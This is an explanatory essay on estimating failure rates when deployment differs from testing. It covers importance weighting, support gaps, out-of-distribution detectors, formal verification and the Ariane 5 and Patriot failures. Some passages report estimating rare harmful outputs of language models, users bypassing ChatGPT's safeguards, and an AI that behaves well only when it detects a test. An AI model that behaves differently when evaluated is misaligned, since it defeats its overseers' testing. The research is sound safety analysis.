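### Weighting the types seen once

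Importance weighting also turns the Good-Turing estimator into an estimator of the deployment missing mass. For each type of failure seen exactly once, the testers add the density ratio of the demand that produced it, where they would normally add 1. They then divide by N. Type i appears exactly once with probability Npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1), so its average contribution is

(1/N) × Npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1) × p′ᵢ/pᵢ = p′ᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1)

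Summed over all types, this is exactly the expected deployment missing mass after N − 1 tests.

The two-currency invoices, which have a density ratio of 1,000, show why the method fails in practice. A single such invoice in the tests adds 1,000/10,000, or 0.1, to the estimate.

| Two-currency invoices in 10,000 tests | Probability | Estimated contribution to the missing mass | True contribution |
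|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 0 | 0.01 |
| One | 9.0% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.009** | **0.009** |

The averages match, but the estimate is wrong in 99.5% of campaigns. It stays at zero until the testers find the error, then jumps to 0.1, even though the error is by then no longer part of the missing mass.

In the campaign described earlier, the tests included no two-currency invoice. Each of the five causes of error that appeared only once has a weight of 0.99, because ordinary invoices become slightly less common when the exporters arrive. Reweighting therefore lowers the estimate of the missing mass from 0.0005 to 0.000495, while the true value rises to about 0.0105.

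### Effective sample size

A common measure of how much unequal weights reduce the precision of an estimate is the *effective sample size*, which is N divided by the average squared weight. For the invoice program, the average squared weight is 10.98, so the 10,000 tests have an effective sample size of about 910, meaning they are roughly as informative as 910 invoices drawn after release.

The average squared weight also appears in an early theoretical result by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*. If M is the largest possible weight and d₂ the average squared weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error rate exceeds the weighted estimate by no more than

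2M ln(1/δ)/(3N) + √(2d₂ ln(1/δ)/N)

At 95% confidence, this margin is 28 percentage points for the invoice program. If the two profiles were identical, it would be about 2.5 points.

Cortes and colleagues also show that more data may not help. In one of their examples, the sampled values follow a bell curve and the target values follow one ten times as wide. A few extreme values dominate the total because the largest weight grows almost as fast as the sample. They also trained a classifier on weighted examples. Its error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 examples when the training data were 0.3 times as spread out as the target data, but it learned quickly when they were 0.75 times as spread out. In theory, the average squared weight for bell curves is finite only if this ratio exceeds about 0.71.

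For rare failures, even the effective sample size is too high. A sample of 910 invoices from after release would almost certainly include one in two currencies, whereas fewer than one in ten of the 10,000-test campaigns do. Testers also often calculate the effective sample size from their own sample, dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. The result is highest, at 10,000, when the tests include no two-currency invoice, because all the weights are then equal. If the tests include one, the result is 118.

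Many practitioners cap large weights. With a cap of 20, a two-currency invoice would add 0.002 to the estimated missing mass instead of 0.1, but its average contribution would be 50 times too low. In an experiment by Cortes and colleagues, capping made no difference until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, and then performance got worse. For the invoice program, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N only reduces the 0.1 to 0.092, and it makes the estimate biased.

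As with the reactor protection system, if no test fails, the estimated probability of failure on demand (pfd) is zero whatever the weights, so the testers need an upper bound on the pfd instead.

### Weights estimated from data

Testers usually don't know the density ratios exactly, so they have to estimate them by comparing the test demands with a sample of demands from deployment. If they could also judge the system's responses to that sample, they might not need weights at all. Suppose a pilot with exporters supplies 10,000 invoices, about 100 of them in two currencies. In nine test campaigns out of ten, the tests contain no such invoice, so there is no failure to weight. When they contain one, the estimated share of two-currency invoices in the tests is one in 10,000, which is ten times too high, so the estimated weight is about 100 instead of 1,000. On average, two-currency errors therefore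 add about 0.001 to the estimated pfd, when they should add 0.01.

Dividing one estimated probability by another works worst where the tests have little data. *Photo-z Estimation* (2016), a study of how to estimate galaxies' redshifts from their brightness and colour, warns that this method enlarges errors where the sampled distribution is close to zero. In that study, the galaxies with known redshifts were a poor match for the rest. About 80% of the known galaxies had an estimated weight of zero, so most of the labelled data was uninformative about the galaxies of interest.

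Another approach is to train a classifier to tell test demands from deployment demands and convert its predictions into ratios. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that this usually works if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions is below about 20 nats. For larger gaps, the ratios were often severely wrong, and exponentially more data reduced the error only linearly. The paper's remedy is to estimate a chain of smaller ratios between intermediate distributions. Researchers still use widely separated distributions as a hard test, as in *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025). The invoice program's divergence is only 0.059 nats, but its tests contain too few examples of the class that matters.

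*Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) reports that the usual training methods for estimating density ratios favour accuracy on small ratios, although many applications depend on large ones. The paper proposes methods that favour accuracy on large ratios instead. Using the resulting weights to choose settings for machine-learning models led to better choices on two of three data sets with one selection method and on all three with another.

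Testers who don't trust any single set of weights can look for the worst case among many deployment distributions. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) considers distributions close to a nominal one and uses importance sampling to calculate the probabilities needed to find the worst case. Its algorithm samples normally distributed inputs near a convex failure region whose position is known, but software testers rarely know where the failures are.

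### Rare outputs of language models

A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, so it may answer a request safely thousands of times and then harmfully once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues studied this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), using 313 harmful requests from the safety benchmark StrongREJECT. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it picked tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

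To estimate these small probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity so that it refused less often. They sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Both models provide the probability of every token, so the weights can be calculated directly from them. At each token, the method can mix in some of the original model's probabilities so that every answer the original model could give remains possible. This keeps the weights finite, but they can still become very large over a long answer.

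The estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 direct samples, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of the smallest estimates.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, got less accurate results from Angell and colleagues' method when they compared it with their own. For requests about illegal goods, direct sampling from Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful-answer rate of 0.25%. With 1,024 answers per run, Angell and colleagues' method gave an average estimate of 0.57%, and the harmful answers had an effective sample size of only 1. Another weighted method gave zero in all five runs. Liu and colleagues' method gave an average estimate of 0.31%. It samples only from the original model, copies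 partial answers that seem likely to turn harmful, and divides their weight among the copies.

Weighted samples may also be unsuitable if the definition of failure changes. In a separate experiment on toxic stories, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of "toxic" and reused the old samples. The two methods that sample from an altered distribution then gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on the original kind of failure. Most versions of Liu and colleagues' method gave estimates within a few per cent of the direct estimate.

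The closest parallel to the two-currency invoices comes from Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They studied the open-weight model Qwen3-8B after it was fine-tuned to write secure code. They reversed the effect of that training to make insecure programs common enough to study, and sampled 1,024 programs for each estimate. They then estimated the original failure rate by reweighting and by extrapolation, which assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly as the reversal is undone.

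| Share of the original model's failures whose program also appeared in the sample | Measured failure rate | Reweighted estimate ÷ measured rate | Extrapolated estimate ÷ measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 11 | 0.86 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 61% | 0.11% | 4.56 | 1.26 |
| 82% | 1.4% | 1.28 | 1.11 |
| 90–100% (seven cases) | 0.009–2.9% | 0.80–1.37 | 1.16–5.03 |

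Reweighting worked well when the sample contained nearly all the programs that made up the original failures. In the first row, the sample contained none of them, and the estimate was 77 times too low. The estimate's 95% interval ran from 0.008 to 0.02 times the measured rate, because the interval cannot account for kinds of failure that the sample lacks. In the second row, one rare failure with a large weight made the estimate 11 times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues could calculate the shares in the first column only because they had also measured the failures directly, which an ordinary tester would not have the resources to do.

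*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains an altered model to produce the rare output and uses the effective sample size to limit how far it departs from the original. In the paper's most easily checked experiments, on outputs with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting training. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small older model, 95% of the estimates for such outputs were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

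These methods correct for how the testers sampled the answers, but they treat the set of requests as fixed. How often users get harmful answers also depends on how often they make each request and how they word it. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million, compared with 19% for the worst paraphrase.

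Angell and colleagues also used risk estimates for some requests to predict the highest risk among others. They randomly divided 7,725 paraphrases into an "evaluation" set and a "deployment" set, and the predictions were accurate. But a random division gives both sets the same distribution, so the experiment did not test a change of profile. To correct for such a change, the testers would have to multiply each answer's weight by its request's density ratio. Angell and colleagues leave modelling ordinary users' requests to future work.

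## Events that the tests could not have produced

Importance weighting cannot account for deployment demands that had no chance of appearing in the tests, because there are no test results to reweight. The two-currency invoices were merely rare in testing, so testing about 300,000 domestic invoices would probably have exposed the error. If the testers had drawn from an archive without any two-currency invoices, no number of tests would have exposed it.

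A distribution's *support* is the set of demands to which it gives positive probability. When the deployment distribution's support includes demands outside the test profile's support, test results alone provide no information about failures on those demands.

### The two-worlds argument

Suppose the invoice program's testers drew every test from an archive that held only printed invoices, and the program misread 5% of them. After release, 4% of invoices are handwritten, and the rest resemble the archive. If the program reads every handwritten invoice correctly, it misreads 0.96 × 5%, or 4.8%, of all invoices. If it misreads every handwritten invoice, the total is 4.8% + 4%, or 8.8%. The results of the 10,000 tests would be the same in both cases, as would the results of 10 million tests from the same archive.

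More generally, let e be the total deployment probability of demands that have zero probability in testing. Let a be the probability that a deployment demand is one the tests could produce and the system fails on it. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then a in world A and a + e in world B.

1. The tests never include a demand on which the two worlds differ, so every possible set of test results has the same probability in both.
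2. An estimator is a rule that turns test results into a number T. Since the results have the same distribution in both worlds, so does T.
3. The two true values are e apart. Whatever T is, |T − a| + |T − (a + e)| ≥ e.
4. Averaged over many campaigns, the errors in the two worlds therefore add up to at least e, so in at least one world the average error is e/2 or more.

This result holds for any number of tests. For the invoice program, e/2 is two percentage points. A tester who knew both the 4.8% and the 4% could limit the error to that by always answering 6.8%, but test results don't reveal the 4% either. The same argument applies to the deployment missing mass. Handwritten invoices add 0.04 to it in world B and nothing in world A, while the Good-Turing estimate is the same in both.

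A Bayesian tester who starts out 90% sure that she is in world A rather than world B will still be 90% sure after a million tests. She could reasonably believe that a program which reads print well probably reads handwriting well too, but then her conclusion about handwriting depends on that belief, which these tests can't check.

A tiny probability of testing an event is hardly better than zero. If one in a trillion documents in the archive were a handwritten invoice, a million tests would have a one-in-a-million chance of including one.

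Machine-learning researchers have used the same construction to study *domain adaptation*, in which a program learns from labelled examples of one distribution and then predicts labels under another, the target distribution. For a tester, the label would be "pass" or "fail". In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also give the learner unlabelled target examples, much as a tester might have a log of real demands without knowing how the system would handle them. They construct two labelling rules that agree on every labelled example the learner could receive and disagree on every target example. A predictor's error rates on the target examples under the two rules therefore add up to 1. As a result, any learning method has at least a 50% chance, under one of the rules, of being wrong on half or more of the target examples.

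Importance weighting assumes that the system responds to a given demand the same way in testing and deployment. Ben-David and colleagues prove that this assumption is not enough, even when the two distributions look almost identical. In one of their constructions, the labelled examples all lie on odd-numbered points of a fine scale and the target examples all lie on even-numbered points. A histogram would show nearly the same shape for both, but they have no point in common. Processing the inputs until the two sets look alike doesn't help either, because it cannot create labels where there were none (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

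A test profile can include infinitely many demands and still omit those that would reveal a difference. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, consider an infinite set of inputs and at least three candidate patterns of yes-or-no labels. On any input, two of three patterns must agree, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the samples come only from those inputs, the pair cannot be told apart, however large the sample. If every input has positive probability and the number of patterns is finite, a large enough sample is sufficient to distinguish them.

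Several fields avoid this problem by assuming that any event possible in deployment was also possible in testing. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) lists the names for this assumption: absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling.

A small sample of the inputs missing from the tests is more useful than any amount of data that excludes them. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that having some labelled target examples can change the learner's situation drastically. If the testers obtained 74 random handwritten invoices and the program read them all correctly, they could be 95% confident that it misreads fewer than 4% of such invoices. Handwriting would then add at most 0.16 percentage points to the overall error rate, instead of up to four.

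### Kinds of novelty

Everyone knew that handwritten invoices existed. Other new demands arise only because the system has changed or because people have started to use it.

| Kind of novelty | Example for the invoice program | Could more tests from the same source reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A known condition left out of testing | Handwritten invoices | No, but testers can add the condition |
| A new combination of familiar conditions | A faint scan of a two-currency invoice | Yes, if the source can produce the combination |
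| A new capability or tool | The program can now pay invoices | No |
| People who adapt | Fraudsters learn which layouts it misreads | Seldom, because the demands depend on the release |
| Changes the system causes | Suppliers redesign invoices to suit the program | Only if the source reacts to the system |

Testers often leave out a known condition for practical reasons. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) estimated how new versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT would behave by replaying users' conversations with earlier versions. The researchers excluded conversations with file attachments because their software couldn't handle them, so their tests could not have produced a failure that only an attachment can trigger. They also excluded such conversations when they checked the forecasts after release, so the comparison is fair but provides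 no evidence about attachments.

A combination of conditions can be as hard to observe in testing as a condition missing from the tests. In the domestic tests, faint scans made up one invoice in 100 and two-currency invoices made up one in 100,000. If the two conditions are independent, one invoice in ten million has both, and testers would need about 30 million invoices for a 95% chance of seeing one. If they had instead collected faint scans from one archive and two-currency invoices from another, the combination might have had no chance of appearing.

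A new tool lets users make requests that earlier users could not have made. For example, if an invoice program gains the ability to pay bills, its old records contain no payment requests, so replaying them would never test a payment. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that old conversations may not reveal rare dangers that come with new abilities.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives examples of people adapting to a system after it is deployed. A driverless car might complete a million miles without trouble, but if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars, those miles no longer represent the traffic it drives in. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. These users were looking for whatever the evaluators had missed, so their prompts were nothing like a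 random sample from the tests.

Systems can also change their own surroundings. For example, a new controller can move a plant into states that its predecessor never produced. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of powerful AI should assume the distribution will shift, because using such systems creates unprecedented situations.

They also mention an extreme case, in which an AI system recognises features that occur only in tests and behaves well when it detects them. Every real demand then differs from every test demand in a way that affects the system's behaviour. In the two-worlds argument, this makes e equal to 1, and no estimator can guarantee an average error below one half, which is no better than answering "50%" without running any tests.

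### The tested domain and everything outside it

Something can still be claimed if the testers know how often deployment leaves the tested domain. Every failure happens either inside or outside that domain, so

pfd = P(inside) × P(failure, given inside) + P(outside) × P(failure, given outside)

The probability of being inside is at most 1, and so is the probability of failure outside. Therefore

pfd ≤ P(outside) + P(failure, given inside)

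The last term has to refer to the mix of demands inside the domain during deployment. If that mix differs from the test profile, the testers need the corrections from earlier sections.

Suppose one demand in 1,000 falls outside the tested domain, and the system fails on one in a million demands inside it. Even if it fails on every demand outside, the overall probability of failure per demand is at most 0.001 + 0.000001, or 0.001001, nearly all of it from the outside demands. Testers need about three million failure-free tests to support the one-in-a-million figure with 95% confidence. With only 3,000, the inside term would be 0.001 and the bound about 0.002, so a thousand times as much testing only halves the bound.

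The probability that a demand falls outside the domain also needs evidence. About 3,000 recorded demands from real use, with none outside the domain, would support an upper bound of 0.001 with 95% confidence, provided that someone can recognise an outside demand. If each of the two bounds holds with 95% confidence, their sum is guaranteed to hold with only 90% confidence.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) derives a similar bound for machine learning, which adds a penalty for lack of support to the error on the original data. The paper counts an input as unsupported if it is more common in the target data than in the original data and its density in the original data is below a chosen threshold. Such a threshold is also useful to testers because it excludes the one-in-a-trillion invoices from the domain.

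### Operational design domains and run-time checks

Developers of driverless cars try to control the outside term by declaring an operational design domain, such as dry roads in one city at up to 60 km/h. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) treats this domain as part of the safety claim, so extending the claim to other conditions requires further evidence. But rain can start during a drive, so the car also needs a check that detects when it has left the domain, and a fallback, such as pulling over.

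The benefit can be large. Suppose one demand in 1,000 is outside the domain, the check catches 99% of these, and the fallback fails one time in 1,000. The check also raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary demands, and each false alarm triggers the fallback.

| Source of failure | Largest contribution to the pfd |
|---|---|
| Outside demands that the check misses | 0.00001 |
| Fallback failures on outside demands | 0.000001 |
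| Fallback failures after false alarms | 0.00001 |
| Failures on ordinary demands | 0.000001 |
| **Total** | **0.000022** |

The bound falls from 0.001001 to 0.000022, a factor of about 45. It is still 22 times the failure probability inside the domain, and it depends on the check catching 99% of outside demands. A developer can measure that percentage only on the outside demands that somebody has thought of. For the others, the two-worlds argument also applies to the check, so the check may catch all of them or none.

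Some conditions are easy to check, using a map to confirm that the car is in the right city, for example, or a sensor to detect rain. But these checks cover only conditions that someone has listed. The developer in Ladkin and Littlewood's example would not have listed "GPS signal present", because he believed his program didn't use GPS. To catch unlisted conditions, engineers often train a detector to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

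*Local Support Learning* (2026) gives a simple example of how a detector of unfamiliar inputs can fail. Familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the unfamiliar inputs used in training lie between 2 and 3. A detector that accepts everything below 1.5 separates the two groups perfectly. It also accepts every input from −10 to 0, all of which are unfamiliar.

Many detectors instead monitor the system they protect, and flag an input if the system's confidence in its answer is low or its internal representation of the input is unusual. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither sign shows whether an input is new. A classifier trained on cats and dogs has learned only the features that distinguish the two. If an aeroplane shares some of those features, the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence.

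In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard detector gave a random dog picture a higher novelty score than a random familiar picture 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its representations of the two overlapped. On networks trained on a much larger and more varied set of pictures, they improved the same detector's scores by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful features. But the most useful features for one set of unfamiliar pictures worked poorly for others, so engineers would have to know in advance what kind of novelty to expect.

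Some unfamiliar inputs can be detected, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no method can learn to detect every kind, in some cases even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. They also find conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when new images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. A car's detector might flag images of the inside of a garage but miss a new type of road sign. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different situations.

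### What further assumptions buy

Another way to draw conclusions about untested demands is to assume a connection between them and the tested ones. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) study the related problem of predicting how well a new policy would perform from records of an old policy that never took some of the relevant actions. They split the result into a part that can be determined from the records and a part that can't. If we assume only that outcomes lie between known limits, the second part can be anything between those limits. For failures, this gives the gap between world A and world B.

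Khan and colleagues narrow that gap by assuming *smoothness*, meaning that the average outcome can't change faster than a stated rate as conditions change. Suppose engineers tested a controller at temperatures from 0 to 40°C, and it failed on one demand in 1,000 at 0°C. In use, 4% of demands come at temperatures between −10 and 0°C. Without further assumptions, these demands could add as much as 0.04 to the pfd. If the failure probability rises by at most 0.002 for each degree below 0°C, it is at most 0.021 at −10°C, and the cold demands add at most 0.00084.

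The tests can't confirm that the same limit holds below zero. A program that ignores minus signs could work perfectly at 1°C and fail at every temperature below zero. Khan and colleagues advise using knowledge of the subject to choose the measure of distance, and suggest varying the assumed rate to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

Engineers can also extrapolate from a causal mechanism that they expect to stay the same. A car that brakes to a stop in 14 metres from 50 km/h should need about 56 metres from 100 km/h, because the distance grows with the square of the speed. This prediction can be very accurate at untested speeds, as long as the brakes provide the same deceleration. If the brakes overheat in a stop from high speed, the mechanism has changed and the car needs more distance than predicted.

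With a strong enough assumption, a finite set of tests can determine the answers in infinitely many cases. Yang and colleagues cite a theorem that if a yes-or-no rule can run on a simple machine with at most q internal states, its answers on all inputs of up to 2q − 2 symbols determine its answers on inputs of every length. For ten states and two possible symbols, 524,286 test inputs would be enough. The theorem requires testing all of these short inputs, and Yang and colleagues prove that another order of testing can postpone the informative inputs arbitrarily long.

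Dalrymple and colleagues want to replace much of this extrapolation with proof. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, requires a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings (the *world model*) and a precise specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Such a proof can cover situations that no test has produced, if the world model includes them.

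The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps, which a controller that acts ten times a second completes in 28 hours. As with the inside-plus-outside bound, the chance of leaving the conditions that the analysis covers can matter far more than the result of the analysis.

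In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues for extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed but no proof that the craft would land safely.

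*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be easier to defend than one that predicts 43.2, and may be enough for the proof. The post also proposes a monitor that compares observations with the model and hands control to a simpler, more cautious controller if they disagree. In one version, the main controller is allowed to act only while the cautious one could still bring the system back to safety, so the proof has to look only a few steps ahead. Those steps still have to go roughly as the model predicts.

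The post replies more broadly that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing. This is an advantage, because an engineer who reads the assumption that "no load exceeds five tonnes" can install a scale to check loads. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, and it doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought to put in the model.

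### Whether small estimates become meaningless

The physicist Lisa Randall has called a prediction of low risk "meaningless if the uncertainties associated with the underlying assumptions are much greater". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes her and applies the idea to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some feared might destroy the Earth. One physicist had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for such a disaster. Since perhaps one scientific analysis in 10 or 100 contains an error, the paper argues that the upper limit on the risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

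A flawed assessment doesn't imply a disaster, so an upper limit of this kind is not an estimate of the risk. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calculates the probability of a catastrophe when a report puts it at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The paper argues that uncertainty is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other value would be higher than one in a billion. Adding a second, independent argument would make it less likely that all the report's arguments are flawed.

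The same calculation works for test results. If one demand in 1,000 falls outside the tested domain, and the system fails on 1% of those demands and one in a million of the rest, its pfd in deployment is about 0.000011, which is 11 times the figure for the tested domain. The one-in-a-million figure is not meaningless, because it is still correct for the tested domain and supports a deployment pfd of no more than about one in 1,000, even if the system fails on every demand outside that domain.

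Poor test results can show that a system is not good enough, even when good results on the same tests couldn't show that it was adequate. The invoice program misread 5% of printed invoices, so it will misread at least 4.8% of all invoices after release, however well it handles handwriting.

Defenders of testing can also reply that most deployments overlap heavily with the tests. Williams and colleagues provide good evidence of this for ChatGPT. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own users and from users of an earlier version, GPT-5.2. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the choice of conversations changed the estimated rate by a factor of about 2.5 at most. That is accurate enough for a developer who wants to know whether a misbehaviour occurs in one conversation in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

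The reply works when users and tools stay much the same and failures are common enough to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence about large changes in what a model can do. They also note that a million replayed conversations are unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations (the chance is about 10%).

Heavy overlap is also harder to achieve when demands have many features. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that a strict form of overlap between two groups limits their average differences more tightly as the number of recorded characteristics grows. If 1% of deployment demands fall outside the tested range on each feature, and the features are independent, about 5% of demands fall outside it on at least one of five features, and about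 39% on at least one of 50.

Many of these differences won't affect the system. For example, summarising a football match played after the tests probably poses the same problems as summarising an older one. But a request to refund everyone who bought a ticket poses different problems if the model has just gained access to a payment system.

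## Documented gaps in rockets, missiles, driverless cars and clinical models

Investigators have sometimes identified which difference between testing and use caused a system to fail. The tests may have included the relevant situation too rarely (a difference of frequency) or been unable to produce it at all (a missing condition). They may also have lacked *environment fidelity*, which is how closely the test set-up (its tools, state and hardware) reproduces real use, apart from the mix of demands.

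### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up on its first flight, about 39 seconds into the launch sequence. An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to guidance software reused from Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) describes the fault and the tests that missed it.

The fault was in a function that aligns the guidance unit while the rocket stands on the launch pad. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This allowed a countdown stopped in its last seconds to restart without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. The feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

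One of the function's internal values grew with the rocket's horizontal velocity, and the program stored it as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value exceeded the limit about ten seconds before the function would have switched itself off. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

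Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4, whose trajectory could not push it over the limit. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

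Engineers rigorously tested the guidance unit under physical conditions, some harsher than Ariane 5 required, but nobody ran it through a simulated Ariane 5 countdown and flight. They could have done so on the ground by placing the unit on a turntable and feeding it artificial acceleration signals. According to the board, that test would have exposed the fault.

A separate facility simulated many complete flights, including some with equipment failures and abnormal atmospheric conditions. These simulations used Ariane 5's trajectory, but software models replaced both guidance units. The project had planned to include real units but decided against it in 1992, because it considered them already fully qualified and because the facility's electronics could not produce test signals precise enough for the navigation software. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but saw a definite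 risk in assuming that earlier tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit.

The engineers had therefore tested the real unit without the trajectory. Their tests with the trajectory lacked fidelity because they left out the real unit. Either set of tests would have caught the fault if it had included both.

More tests of either kind would not have helped. The probability of this failure was practically zero on Ariane 4, so any number of flights could have succeeded despite the fault. It was probably close to 1 on Ariane 5's planned trajectory, and a single realistic simulation would have been enough to reveal the fault. After the accident, the board reproduced the whole chain of events in simulations using the actual flight data. It recommended adding trajectory data to specifications and test requirements, and running complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible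 before every mission.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, attributes the failure to a clock error that grew the longer the system ran.

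Patriot's designers had expected it to defend against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, at speeds of up to about 1,500 miles per hour. They also expected each battery to operate for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place for long periods and faced Scuds, which flew at about 3,750 miles per hour. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

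When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and examines only that area, known as the *range gate*. The prediction uses the time, which the system's clock counts in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer had only 24 bits for each number. GAO's figures imply that it lost about 0.0000000954 seconds per tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3,600,000 times, so the error was

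3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

The next table gives GAO's figures for the error and the resulting range-gate shift. The last column scales up a measurement from Israel, where the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
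| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, after about 20 hours. The distances in the table assume a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. At 1,676 metres per second (3,750 miles per hour), the shift after 100 hours would be 575 metres, still far too large for Patriot to track the missile.

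The same error was almost harmless in the use the designers had planned for. After four hours, with a target at 1,500 miles per hour, it would shift the gate by only about nine metres. The shift was more than 60 times larger when the system ran 25 times as long and faced a target two and a half times as fast.

GAO does not describe the pre-war tests, so it is unclear whether they included a long run. Even a very large test campaign could have missed the fault. If testers had simulated 3,000 interceptions and restarted the computer before each one, the clock would have reset to zero each time and the error would never have had time to build up. Three thousand successes would support a failure probability below 0.1% with 95% confidence, but only for a system that had just started. Restarting between demands matches real use for a reactor protection system, but not for the system at Dhahran.

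The gap therefore arose mainly because the tests left out a state of the system itself. Even a complete list of possible targets would not have included it.

The Army had the Israeli data two weeks before the attack. The shift is proportional to running time, so officials could easily have calculated the 20-hour limit from the data, but they did not. They assumed that the Israeli experience was unusual and that other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. On 16 February the Army released corrected software, and on 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without specifying a length. Restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have prevented the problem. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

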